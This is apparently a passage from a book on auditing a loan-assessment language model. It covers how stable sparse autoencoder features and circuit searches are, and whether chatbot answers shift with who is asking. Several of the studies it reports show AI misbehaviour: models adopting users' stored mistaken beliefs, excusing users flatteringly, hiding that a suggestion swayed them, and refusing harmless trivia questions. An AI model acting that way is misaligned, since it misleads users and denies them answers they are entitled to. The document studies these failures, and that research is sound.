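Suppose the bank's engineer trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the internal activity of the language model that now reads the loan files, and finds a feature that she labels "missed payments". She also traces a circuit that seems to turn a mention of a missed payment into a refusal. The auditor can test both findings by repeating the engineer's search. The model stays fixed between repeats, so any difference in the findings comes from the search.

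### Matching features across seeds

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, so the auditor trains several SAEs that differ only in their random seed. She compares their features by direction rather than by position, because feature 212 in one SAE has nothing to do with feature 212 in another. Each feature has a decoder vector, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the feature moves the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature has reappeared if another SAE contains one whose cosine similarity to it reaches a threshold, commonly 0.7.

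This threshold is well above what chance would produce. Among 16,384 random directions in a network with 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity below 0.2. But a similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two different features could pass. The auditor should also read some of the texts that activate both features before she treats them as the same.

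A feature's reappearance rate is the share of other SAEs that contain a match for it. As with repeated answers, a few matching reruns are weak evidence. If a feature reappears in five out of five reruns, its true rate could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set their starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. For the smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

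Some of the unmatched features looked convincing. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short runs of letters inside longer words. So an engineer who trains a single SAE can find a clear, well-described feature that a second SAE would have missed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds as a known failure mode of SAEs.

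Later studies found much more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and the other 38% fell in between.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on text embeddings from a Gemini model. They compared two SAEs trained with different seeds at each of three dictionary sizes. The two SAEs shared 91.8% of features at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.

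### Why these figures are hard to compare

| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | What has to match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder only | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | Decoder only | 91.8% |
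| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | Decoder only | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder only | 54.5% |

The table's figures of 30% in 2025 and 90% in 2026 don't show progress, because the studies counted shared features differently. Besides its decoder vector, each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both vectors passed the threshold with the same partner, while the other two studies checked only the decoder.

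These rules can give very different results. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both to the same SAEs, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter rule. Studies also differ in whether they let several features share one partner or require one-to-one pairs. This matters much less, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and matched almost the same features.

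The SAEs also differ. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were allowed to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Peng and colleagues doubled the number of active features for their largest seed comparison, so size may not explain the whole drop to 54.5%. They also had only one alternative seed per size.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Most of these SAEs use the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Gerasimov and colleagues compared it with an older design that penalises feature activity without fixing the number of active features. Only 0.3% of the older design's features were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of runs, compared with 9.8% for TopK. But the older design captured less of what the model does, accounting for 83% of the variation in GPT-2's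 activity compared with 89% for TopK.

Percentages also don't show how many features recur. The 91.8% at the smallest size is 470 features, while the 54.5% at the largest is 17,856, or 38 times as many. Peng and colleagues argue that models build their representations from a fixed stock of basic features, and that larger dictionaries keep the most common of these while adding rarer ones. Consistent with this, about 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. At the larger sizes, features that were active more often were more likely to persist.

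They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, which is a harder test than changing the seed. These SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, usually overlapped by about 1% and never by more than 15%. Similar data alone would therefore poorly explain the SAEs' agreement.

### When the feature changes but the region stays

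Gerasimov and colleagues offer a two-part reply to the pessimistic view that unstable features are noise and that SAEs largely invent what they find. They first show that unstable features carry little of the signal. They removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result into GPT-2 in place of its own activity. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of word positions compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even then, removing the unstable features barely worsened the reconstruction or GPT-2's prediction of the next word, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

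Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of descriptions of stable ones. The features that vary from seed to seed thus respond more often to patterns of spelling than to patterns of meaning.

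The second part of the reply is geometric. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region of the model's activity with three directions at right angles. A second SAE uses three other directions, also at right angles to one another, each of which mixes the first three in the proportions 2, 2 and −1, with the −1 in a different place each time. Both sets cover exactly the same region, but none of the new directions has a similarity above 0.67 with any of the old ones, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 finds no shared features.

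Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The region containing one SAE's unstable features accounted for other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as those SAEs' own regions did. The researchers then built artificial data with 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. All 100 were equally real, so a low reappearance rate does not prove that a feature corresponds to nothing in the model.

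This reply supports the claim that the model's activity contains repeatable structure, but not the engineer's label. If the "missed payments" direction is unstable, she may be able to say that the model uses some region of its activity that includes that direction, but not that the direction itself is one of the model's own units. A regulator who wants a named reason needs the second claim. The recurring region is also broad. By the paper's measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the model's whole activity space, and even a random region of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction.

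The small effect of unstable features is also an average over ordinary text. A feature active on 0.2% of positions can barely change that average, even if it determines the outcome whenever it is active. The auditor therefore has to test an unstable feature on files where it is active before dismissing it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that shared regions explain every unstable feature.

They also give a good reason to run the seed test. When they trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although some features still received high description scores. Heap and colleagues found that description scores often miss this failure, but repeating the training can expose it.

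### Making the dictionary more repeatable

One remedy is to pool features from several SAE training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On four standard benchmark measures, it scored slightly better on two and slightly worse on two. Some of the chosen features became less repeatable during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs to produce one dictionary, and selecting for recurrence tends to leave out rare features.

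Another remedy is weight decay, the penalty that also makes retrained scoring models more alike. When Jedryszek and Crook applied it to SAEs for Pythia-70M, the shared fraction of features rose from less than 2% to about 35% under the strict matching rule. But that fraction counts only "alive" features, and the penalty left most of the dictionary inactive. In the setting they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained alive, so the number of shared features grew much less than the fraction did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

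They also checked whether the surviving features were more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to push its text towards a topic. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. These rates include only features for which a language model could write a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE met that condition, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one did. If the other 115 count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate is 8.0%.

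### How a circuit search amplifies small differences

The engineer's circuit needs a separate test. A typical search starts with pairs of prompts, such as one that mentions a missed payment and one that mentions a payment on time. The software runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the activity passing along one connection with the activity from the second. The connection's importance score for that pair is the resulting change in the output:

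score = output with the connection's activity swapped − output with nothing swapped

The software averages the scores over many pairs and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Those connections are the circuit.

Each step of finding a circuit introduces variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation in GPT-2. Even when calculated exactly, a connection's importance score varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. Exact scores require separate model runs for each of GPT-2's 32,491 connections, so researchers usually estimate all the scores at once from gradients. With one popular gradient-based method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

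Because of the cut-off, a small change in a connection's average score can determine whether it appears in the published circuit. Suppose the software keeps connections that score at least 0.10, and one connection has a true average of 0.11. With 100 pairs of prompts and a standard deviation of half the true average, its measured average would fall below the cut-off in about 3% of samples. If the standard deviation equals the true average, that rises to about 18%. A circuit with many connections near the cut-off can therefore look very different the next time someone runs the search.

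### Resampling the examples

Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens on three standard tasks. In the first, the model works out who receives an object in a sentence, as in the earlier example of Ana and Tom. In the second, it chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. In the third, it completes a year so that it is later than one given in the prompt. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions.

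They used the bootstrap to simulate chance variation in which examples were drawn. They drew examples at random from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then repeated the whole search, doing this 100 times. They also searched with newly generated examples and with reworded prompts.

The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical circuits. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The researchers did not reword the verb task, on which the Llama circuits had very high errors, so the table also gives averages over the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover.

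| What changed | Overlap, all reported cases | Circuit error, all reported cases | Overlap, five common cases | Circuit error, five common cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.56 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| Newly generated examples | 0.79 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.43 share about 60% of their connections. New examples and new wording produce almost the same error on the cases they have in common, so rewording appears better in the overall averages only because the verb task is missing.

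Surprisingly, resampling old examples did more damage than generating new ones. A bootstrap sample contains less information because it repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the originals. But for Llama-3.2-1B on the task with names, the circuit error was 66% in the bootstrap test and 15% with new examples, a gap large enough to suggest that this is not the only difference between the two tests. The bootstrap figures are good evidence that one circuit from one data set is unreliable, but weaker evidence that sampling matters more than wording.

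The results also varied by model. On the verb task, all 100 bootstrap circuits for GPT-2 were identical and had an error of 8%. For Llama-3.2-1B on the same task, the circuits found using newly generated examples were fairly stable, with an overlap of 0.80, but they disagreed with the full model on 77% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations with bootstrap results in their tables, only GPT-2 on the verb task meets this standard.

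### Changing the settings or the model

The engineer's choice of settings can affect the circuit even more than her choice of examples. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings of the search software on the instruction-following Llama model for the task with years. One setting produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10, and the two shared only three connections. Their errors were 19% and 20%, too close to favor either circuit on accuracy. Their overlap of 0.086 is low partly because they differ in size. A circuit of 10 connections cannot have an overlap above 0.36 with one of 28.

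Some connections did recur across 330 circuits for GPT-2 on the task with years. The searches selected only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections at least once. Seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. The engineer could defend a claim about those seven much more easily than one about any complete circuit. The study covers one family of search methods and models of up to about a billion parameters, so its exact figures may not hold for other methods or much larger models.

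Retraining a model can change its circuits, as it can change feature attributions, even when the search for the circuit makes no errors. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) avoids search error by testing every possible set of components in small cases. It covers 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, that learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest circuit that met the paper's standard had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. For the task with names, language models that differed only in their training seed needed either two or three attention heads, the components that move information between words.

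### Different connections, same function

Circuits with little overlap may still compute the same thing, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a way to check. The researchers gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. For each model, they searched for a circuit three times in each band and three times in a mixed set, using new examples each time, which produced 75 circuits in total.

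Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within a band. Across the five models, the gap between these two kinds of comparison was between 0.01 and 0.03, which was small but statistically significant. A researcher who ran one search per band would have attributed all of the mismatch between circuits to word frequency.

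The researchers then tested what the connections do by starting with those that every band's circuit contained and adding the ones found in only one band. The gain in accuracy on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the band the added connections came from. If those connections were specialized for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

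The circuits were still not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words gave the right answer for 92% of more common words, but those found with more common words did so for only 72% of rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits differed in structure between frequency bands but largely transferred across them. It did not find the same one-sided pattern.

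A functional test can be too lenient to detect a difference between circuits. One common version keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate on this version than on a stricter one that kept only the selected connections. The researchers therefore used the stricter test, and checked their method on small models they had trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Direct tests had confirmed that these models used different components for the two rules, and the method correctly found that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

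The engineer can apply the same procedure to refusals. She can search for circuits in files from customers in debt and in files from customers with missed payments, several times for each group, then test each circuit on the other group's files. If the circuits work equally well on both, she has no good evidence of two mechanisms, even if they share few connections. She can also keep only the connections that appear in most repeats. In the Pythia models, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points, which suggests that much of what a single search adds or leaves out is noise.

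## Checking whether answers depend on who asks

The engineer looks inside the language model, but the auditor can also test it from outside by changing only what it receives about the person asking. Suppose the bank offers the model to customers as a chatbot. The auditor writes several versions of one question. One describes the user ("I'm a retired accountant"), and others add a name, use a dialect, state a belief or include a memory stored from an earlier conversation. She sends each version many times and attributes only the variation beyond the repeat baseline to the user.

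A test of whether answers depend on who asks should use several kinds of cue to the user's identity. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with eating disorders, reviews earlier evidence that models judged writers of African American English less favourably even when the text did not mention race. It also reviews evidence that names and explicit group labels gave results that differed in size and even in direction. A test that uses only names therefore can't rule out an effect of dialect. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that answers from Llama 3 and Qwen3 varied with the user's ethnicity and gender in every application tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits.

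### Subtracting ordinary variation

Suppose the question is whether checking your own credit report lowers your credit score. The correct answer is no, and the chatbot gives it 90% of the time to a user who describes herself as a student and 50% of the time to a retired accountant. If the auditor asks once as each user, the two answers will conflict 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). But asking twice as the same user would also produce conflicts, 18% of the time for the student (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 50% of the time for the accountant (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The average of these, 34%, is the repeat baseline, so the change of user accounts for only 16 of the 50 percentage points.

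The auditor needs a baseline for each user. If she reran only the accountant's version, she would subtract 50 from 50 and find no effect, while rerunning only the student's would give her 32 points, twice the right figure. She should also report both accuracy rates, because readers can't tell from "16 points" that the accountant gets a wrong answer five times as often as the student.

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) made this kind of comparison for product recommendations. Lists of recommended brands had an overlap of 0.22–0.35 between personas (invented user descriptions) and 0.50–0.61 between reruns of one prompt, where 1 means identical lists. However, the rerun figures came from 30 runs of each prompt, while the persona lists came from only ten, and smaller samples overlap less. With ten runs for the same persona, the overlap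 was 0.42–0.51. This fairer comparison leaves a smaller but still substantial gap of 0.12–0.20.

### ConsistencyAI and the limits of similarity scores

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccine safety, gun control and housing costs. They repeated each request with 100 synthetic personas, sampled to resemble the US population. They then turned the answers into embeddings and averaged the similarity between answers to different personas. Grok-4 had the highest score, 0.91, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 0.67. Average scores by topic ranged from 0.82 for housing costs to 0.92 for the trade deficit, on which the US government publishes standard figures.

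As a control, each model also answered one question, about the health effects of genetically modified (GM) food, 100 times for the same persona. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers across personas than in this control. But one topic can't provide a baseline for the other 14, since some topics produce more varied answers than others. The control also used the same persona for every model, so if that persona happened to draw unusually uniform answers, all 25 comparisons would shift in the same direction.

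Contradictory answers can have similar embeddings, as the chapter on repeated questions explained, and answers that agree on the facts can have different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about whether the US–Mexico border was secure, with analogies such as comparing border documents to a library card, and these answers formed a separate cluster. Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 0.49 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where several of its answers were empty or invalid. Neither result shows that any user received a false fact.

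The researchers also compared which organizations, agencies and other named entities appeared in the answers. On this measure, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across personas than in the control. Tossing a coin for each model would give 14 or more heads about a third of the time. Banyas and colleagues conclude that changing the persona mainly shifts the emphasis, while the names stay much the same. But the measure doesn't capture how the names are used. Two answers can both cite the World Health Organization, one for its view that approved GM foods are unlikely to be harmful and the other for its advice to assess each food separately.

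A model's choice of which true facts to present can also matter. On border security, Qwen3-Max began some answers with enforcement and others with geography. The users who got enforcement first were 39 on average, compared with 21 for the others. Both kinds of answer may be accurate, but they could leave readers with different ideas of how secure the border is.

Banyas and colleagues use the mean score of all 25 models, 0.8555, as a pass mark, so the mark depends on which models are tested. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mean would rise to 0.863, and three models that had passed (Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Nemo) would fail even though their answers hadn't changed. If every model became less consistent, the pass mark would drop. The mark also isn't adjusted for each model's repeat baseline, so a model whose answers vary a lot for everyone can fail without treating users differently.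 A model that gives everyone the same false facts can still pass.

### Questions with one right answer

Testing accuracy avoids the problem of measuring how similar answers are. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used five sets of factual questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), SimpleQA (short questions, most of which the models got wrong), PubMedQA (biomedical research), GPQA (advanced science) and TabFact (statements about tables). They removed any question that either of two classifiers labelled subjective, then put a short persona before each remaining question. Some personas matched the subject, while others were drawn at random from a public collection. Other groups of personas varied the user's authority, reading level and readiness to believe claims, or made the user hostile. In the main experiments, the researchers also told the models to answer objectively.

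The effects were largest on PubMedQA:

| Model | No persona | Persona fits the question | Random persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Random personas significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models here, but they didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy on GPQA. On TriviaQA, only Claude Sonnet 3 got significantly worse, falling from 87.6% to 60.0%. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to cause such drops, because it should change about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

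Many of the lost answers were refusals. The researchers reviewed 2,000 cases in which a random persona had changed whether the answer was correct, and in 868 of them the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the persona. One model would not tell a professional swimmer who invented the hovercraft, because the question did not seem related to swimming. Another treated a safecracker's question about the Greek parliament as a request for help with a crime. The auditor should count refusals separately from false answers, since a customer who gets no answer can still look elsewhere.

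The gains from fitting personas also need careful interpretation, because a persona can contain a clue to the answer. For example, one persona written for a question about where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff had studied medicine was a student researching the history of his field "in German universities".

The user's attitude made a large difference on SimpleQA. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 31.5% of the questions correctly with no persona, but 16.0% for sceptical users and 14.5% for credulous ones. All the models in this study are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

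### Stored memories in newer models

Many chatbots now store details about their users and add them to later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can save these details without being asked, so a user may not know what its answers depend on.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memories of a user's mistaken belief can make a model change a right answer. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception and had three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) reduce each conversation to a few notes. They then asked the model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history, averaged over five runs.

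| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Question and full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Question and Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Question and MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Question and Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row is a repeat baseline. After subtracting it, the Mem0 notes have an effect of about 2 points on science and medicine and 40 points on moral questions. The moral questions had two options and came from a collection that left out controversial norms, so the mistaken answer was one most people would reject. Other models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0 notes.

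Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the notes, which can keep the user's claim but drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memories of correct beliefs fixed 72–87% of wrong answers to moral questions and 38–43% of those on science and medicine. The notes thus pull the model towards the user's view, whether or not that view is right. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise found that misleading memories reduced accuracy on factual questions in all three models it tested.

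### Simulated and real users

Most of these experiments used invented people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead used two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent 90 queries each on average. The researchers gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted how often the models' advice did not suggest any fault on the writer's part.

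Adding a memory profile based on a student's conversations raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not significantly change it for GPT-5.1. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may account for some of the increase.

As a control, the study also added unrelated conversations of the same length with no personal details. For Llama 4 Scout, these raised the rate by 15 points, compared with 25 points for the students' own conversations. Much of the apparent effect of the user may therefore come from having a long conversation in the prompt. Auditors who test memories should include irrelevant ones of similar length.

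Personas may also misrepresent how people differ. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) used three posts by each of 1,667 people in different online communities. When a model simulated these people with fixed personas, almost all the variation in the measured traits was between people, compared with almost none in the real posts. A real customer may come across differently each time she writes, while a persona's description stays the same. Persona tests can therefore show that a cue changes an answer, but not how often real customers would see such a change.

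### Separating helpful adaptation from changed facts

A good chatbot should adapt to its users in some ways. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a sample instruction that allows the framing and examples of a factual answer to vary by user, even if the core answer is the same for everyone. To test whether a model does this, the auditor can first sort her questions by whether the right answer depends on the user. The answer to "Which of my debts should I pay off first?" does, while the answer to the question about checking a credit report does not. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark this way, with 500 questions that require the user's history and 500 factual ones whose answers should stay the same. A model that ignores its users or always agrees with them can't do well on both halves.

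For longer answers, the auditor can compare the claims in each version, as with the bank's refusal letters, and check whether any difference follows from something relevant about the user. Omitting a warning about fees would count against the chatbot even if the rest of the answer were true.

Simpler language can also put a user at a disadvantage. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o, explain mathematics and science problems to students whose profiles described different backgrounds. The profiles listed traits such as income, disability, race or caste, but included no examples of the student's work. The reading level of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 school grades between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles. A model could reasonably simplify an explanation because a student had misunderstood an earlier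 one, but a low income is not evidence of misunderstanding.

### When the reasons change

The reasoning behind an answer can also vary with the user. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 422 open-ended questions for which three annotators agreed that the asker's identity was irrelevant. The researchers ran each question with and without a personal detail such as age, occupation or disability. A language model labelled each step of the written reasoning by the kind of value it appealed to, such as personal feelings or preventing harm, and the researchers measured how much the sequence of labels changed between the two versions.

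The researchers compared the results with a repeat baseline and two controls. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding meaningless filler raised the measure by 11% over the baseline, which was not statistically significant. Adding a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it by 78%. In all four models tested, all ten types of personal detail changed the reasoning significantly more than filler did. The final answers often remained plausible, so checking only the answers could miss the change. However, the written reasoning may not match what drove the answer.

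Such differences are hard to interpret without a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) asked five models to explain identical decisions about people with different names, so it varied the person judged rather than the person asking. The paired explanations differed in length by an average of 30 words, ignoring which was longer. Two pairs that differ by +30 and −30 words would give the same average, even though neither group gets longer explanations. Reruns with the same name could also produce a similar figure. When the direction of the difference is included, explanations for racial minorities were on average only 2 words shorter than those for white people, and the difference was not significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. This difference was significant and is better evidence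 of unequal treatment.

Models also often fail to disclose that the user influenced their answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the prompt included the suggestion, but in at most one of four reruns without it. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged the suggestion in 1–31% of such cases. GPT-5.5 acknowledged the suggestion in 55%, but also credited it in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

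With four reruns, a model that picks the suggested answer a quarter of the time, whatever the user suggests, would still count as influenced in about 18% of cases by chance. Reruns can also provide training data. Zhou and colleagues used them to teach four smaller models when to credit outside information, and all four then did better than every frontier model the researchers tested. Qwen3-8B, one of the four, still made mistakes in about one in six responses, and the researchers recommend that people making high-stakes decisions also rerun the question without the suggestion.

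## Checking whether people read the same explanation alike

Readers may interpret the same explanation differently. Suppose the bank shows applicants and loan officers the same chart for one refusal, in which debt contributed −0.175 to the score and income −0.075. An applicant may conclude that paying off part of her debt will raise her score, while an officer may conclude that the model is too harsh on debt. To test for such differences, the auditor shows the same explanation to different readers.

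### Asking what readers would predict or do

The auditor shows the chart to several people from each group and asks what they would now predict or do. The chart shows which factor lowered the score most, but not whether the score would rise if the applicant paid off $4,000 of debt, because it only compares her present debt with other customers' debts. If she owes $20,000 and the model penalizes any debt above $15,000 equally, paying off $4,000 would not raise her score. When the auditor asks about the $4,000, the right answer is "I can't tell from this chart", so the auditor has to offer that option.

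She also needs to report agreement and correctness separately. Suppose nine out of ten applicants say that the score would rise and one says "can't tell", which is the correct answer, while ten loan officers split evenly between the two answers. Pairs of applicants agree 80% of the time and pairs of officers 44%. But only 10% of the applicants are right, compared with 50% of the officers, so the applicants understand the explanation less well even though they agree more often.

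Applicants and officers disagree 50% of the time, but subtracting the average disagreement within each group, as in the tests of different users, leaves only 12 percentage points. The auditor should also test some people twice, with a similar chart the second time, to see how much one person's answers vary.

Asking people how clear or trustworthy they find the chart would be quicker, but it wouldn't show what they concluded from it. The applicant who would pay off $4,000 and the officer who would overrule the model might both give it the highest rating. In the first experiment in *Selective Explanations* (2023), people felt they understood the AI better when they saw explanations narrowed with human input, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that explanations can affect people's perceptions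 and their performance in opposite directions.

### Close ratings with almost no reliability

Ratings can also look consistent when they carry little information. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Manifestation Unit Protocol, which stores facts about a network's components so that people can ask about them in plain language. Nine evaluators, from beginners to experts, made 315 evaluations of the system's answers about a face-generating network, rating seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness, from 1 to 5. On average, 78.4% of paired ratings were within one point of each other, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single evaluator was only 0.066.

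Both figures can be right because the ratings were bunched near the top of the scale. Suppose evaluators ignored the answers and rated at random, giving a 5 in 35% of cases, a 4 in 40%, a 3 in 20% and a 2 in 5%. Their average rating would be 4.05, close to the actual 4.01. Two of these ratings would be identical 32.5% of the time and within one point 78.5% of the time. The actual figures were 32.1% and 78.4%, so the high agreement within one point is no evidence that the evaluators were responding to the same thing.

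This doesn't prove that the evaluators rated carelessly. The answers may have been about equally good, leaving little difference to detect. In either case, one evaluator's ratings are almost no help in identifying the better answers. With an ICC of 0.066, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging ratings from about 57 evaluators.

The rating gap between expertise levels is too small to explain the low ICC. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low ICC to experts being stricter, and argue that the evaluators still agreed on relative quality. Experts did give lower ratings, averaging 3.76 compared with 4.11 for intermediates and 4.17 for beginners. But 46.3% of the paired ratings differed by exactly one point and 21.6% by at least two, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 + 4 × 0.216 = 1.33. The gap of 0.41 between beginners and experts accounts for at most about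 0.41² = 0.17 of that, and removing it would raise the ICC only to about 0.08.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 297 evaluations of answers about an image classifier. The gap between beginners and experts was larger, at 0.65, but the same correction raised the ICC only from 0.060 to about 0.08.

Rankings provide another check, because a strict evaluator and a lenient one can still put the seven qualities in the same order. Agreement between the rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.26 for the first system and 0.08 for the second. For nine random rankings, W would average about 0.11. The experts' greater strictness therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

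### Reading too much into an explanation

Readers can also agree on a wrong interpretation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP chart, a list of the smallest changes that would have produced a different result, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

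All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which feature had mattered most to the current score, though the curves don't show this. They also assumed that the same curves applied to other applicants. Seven thought the features in the list of smallest changes were the most important reasons for the score. Four thought the SHAP chart showed which way to change a feature. One of them reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low.

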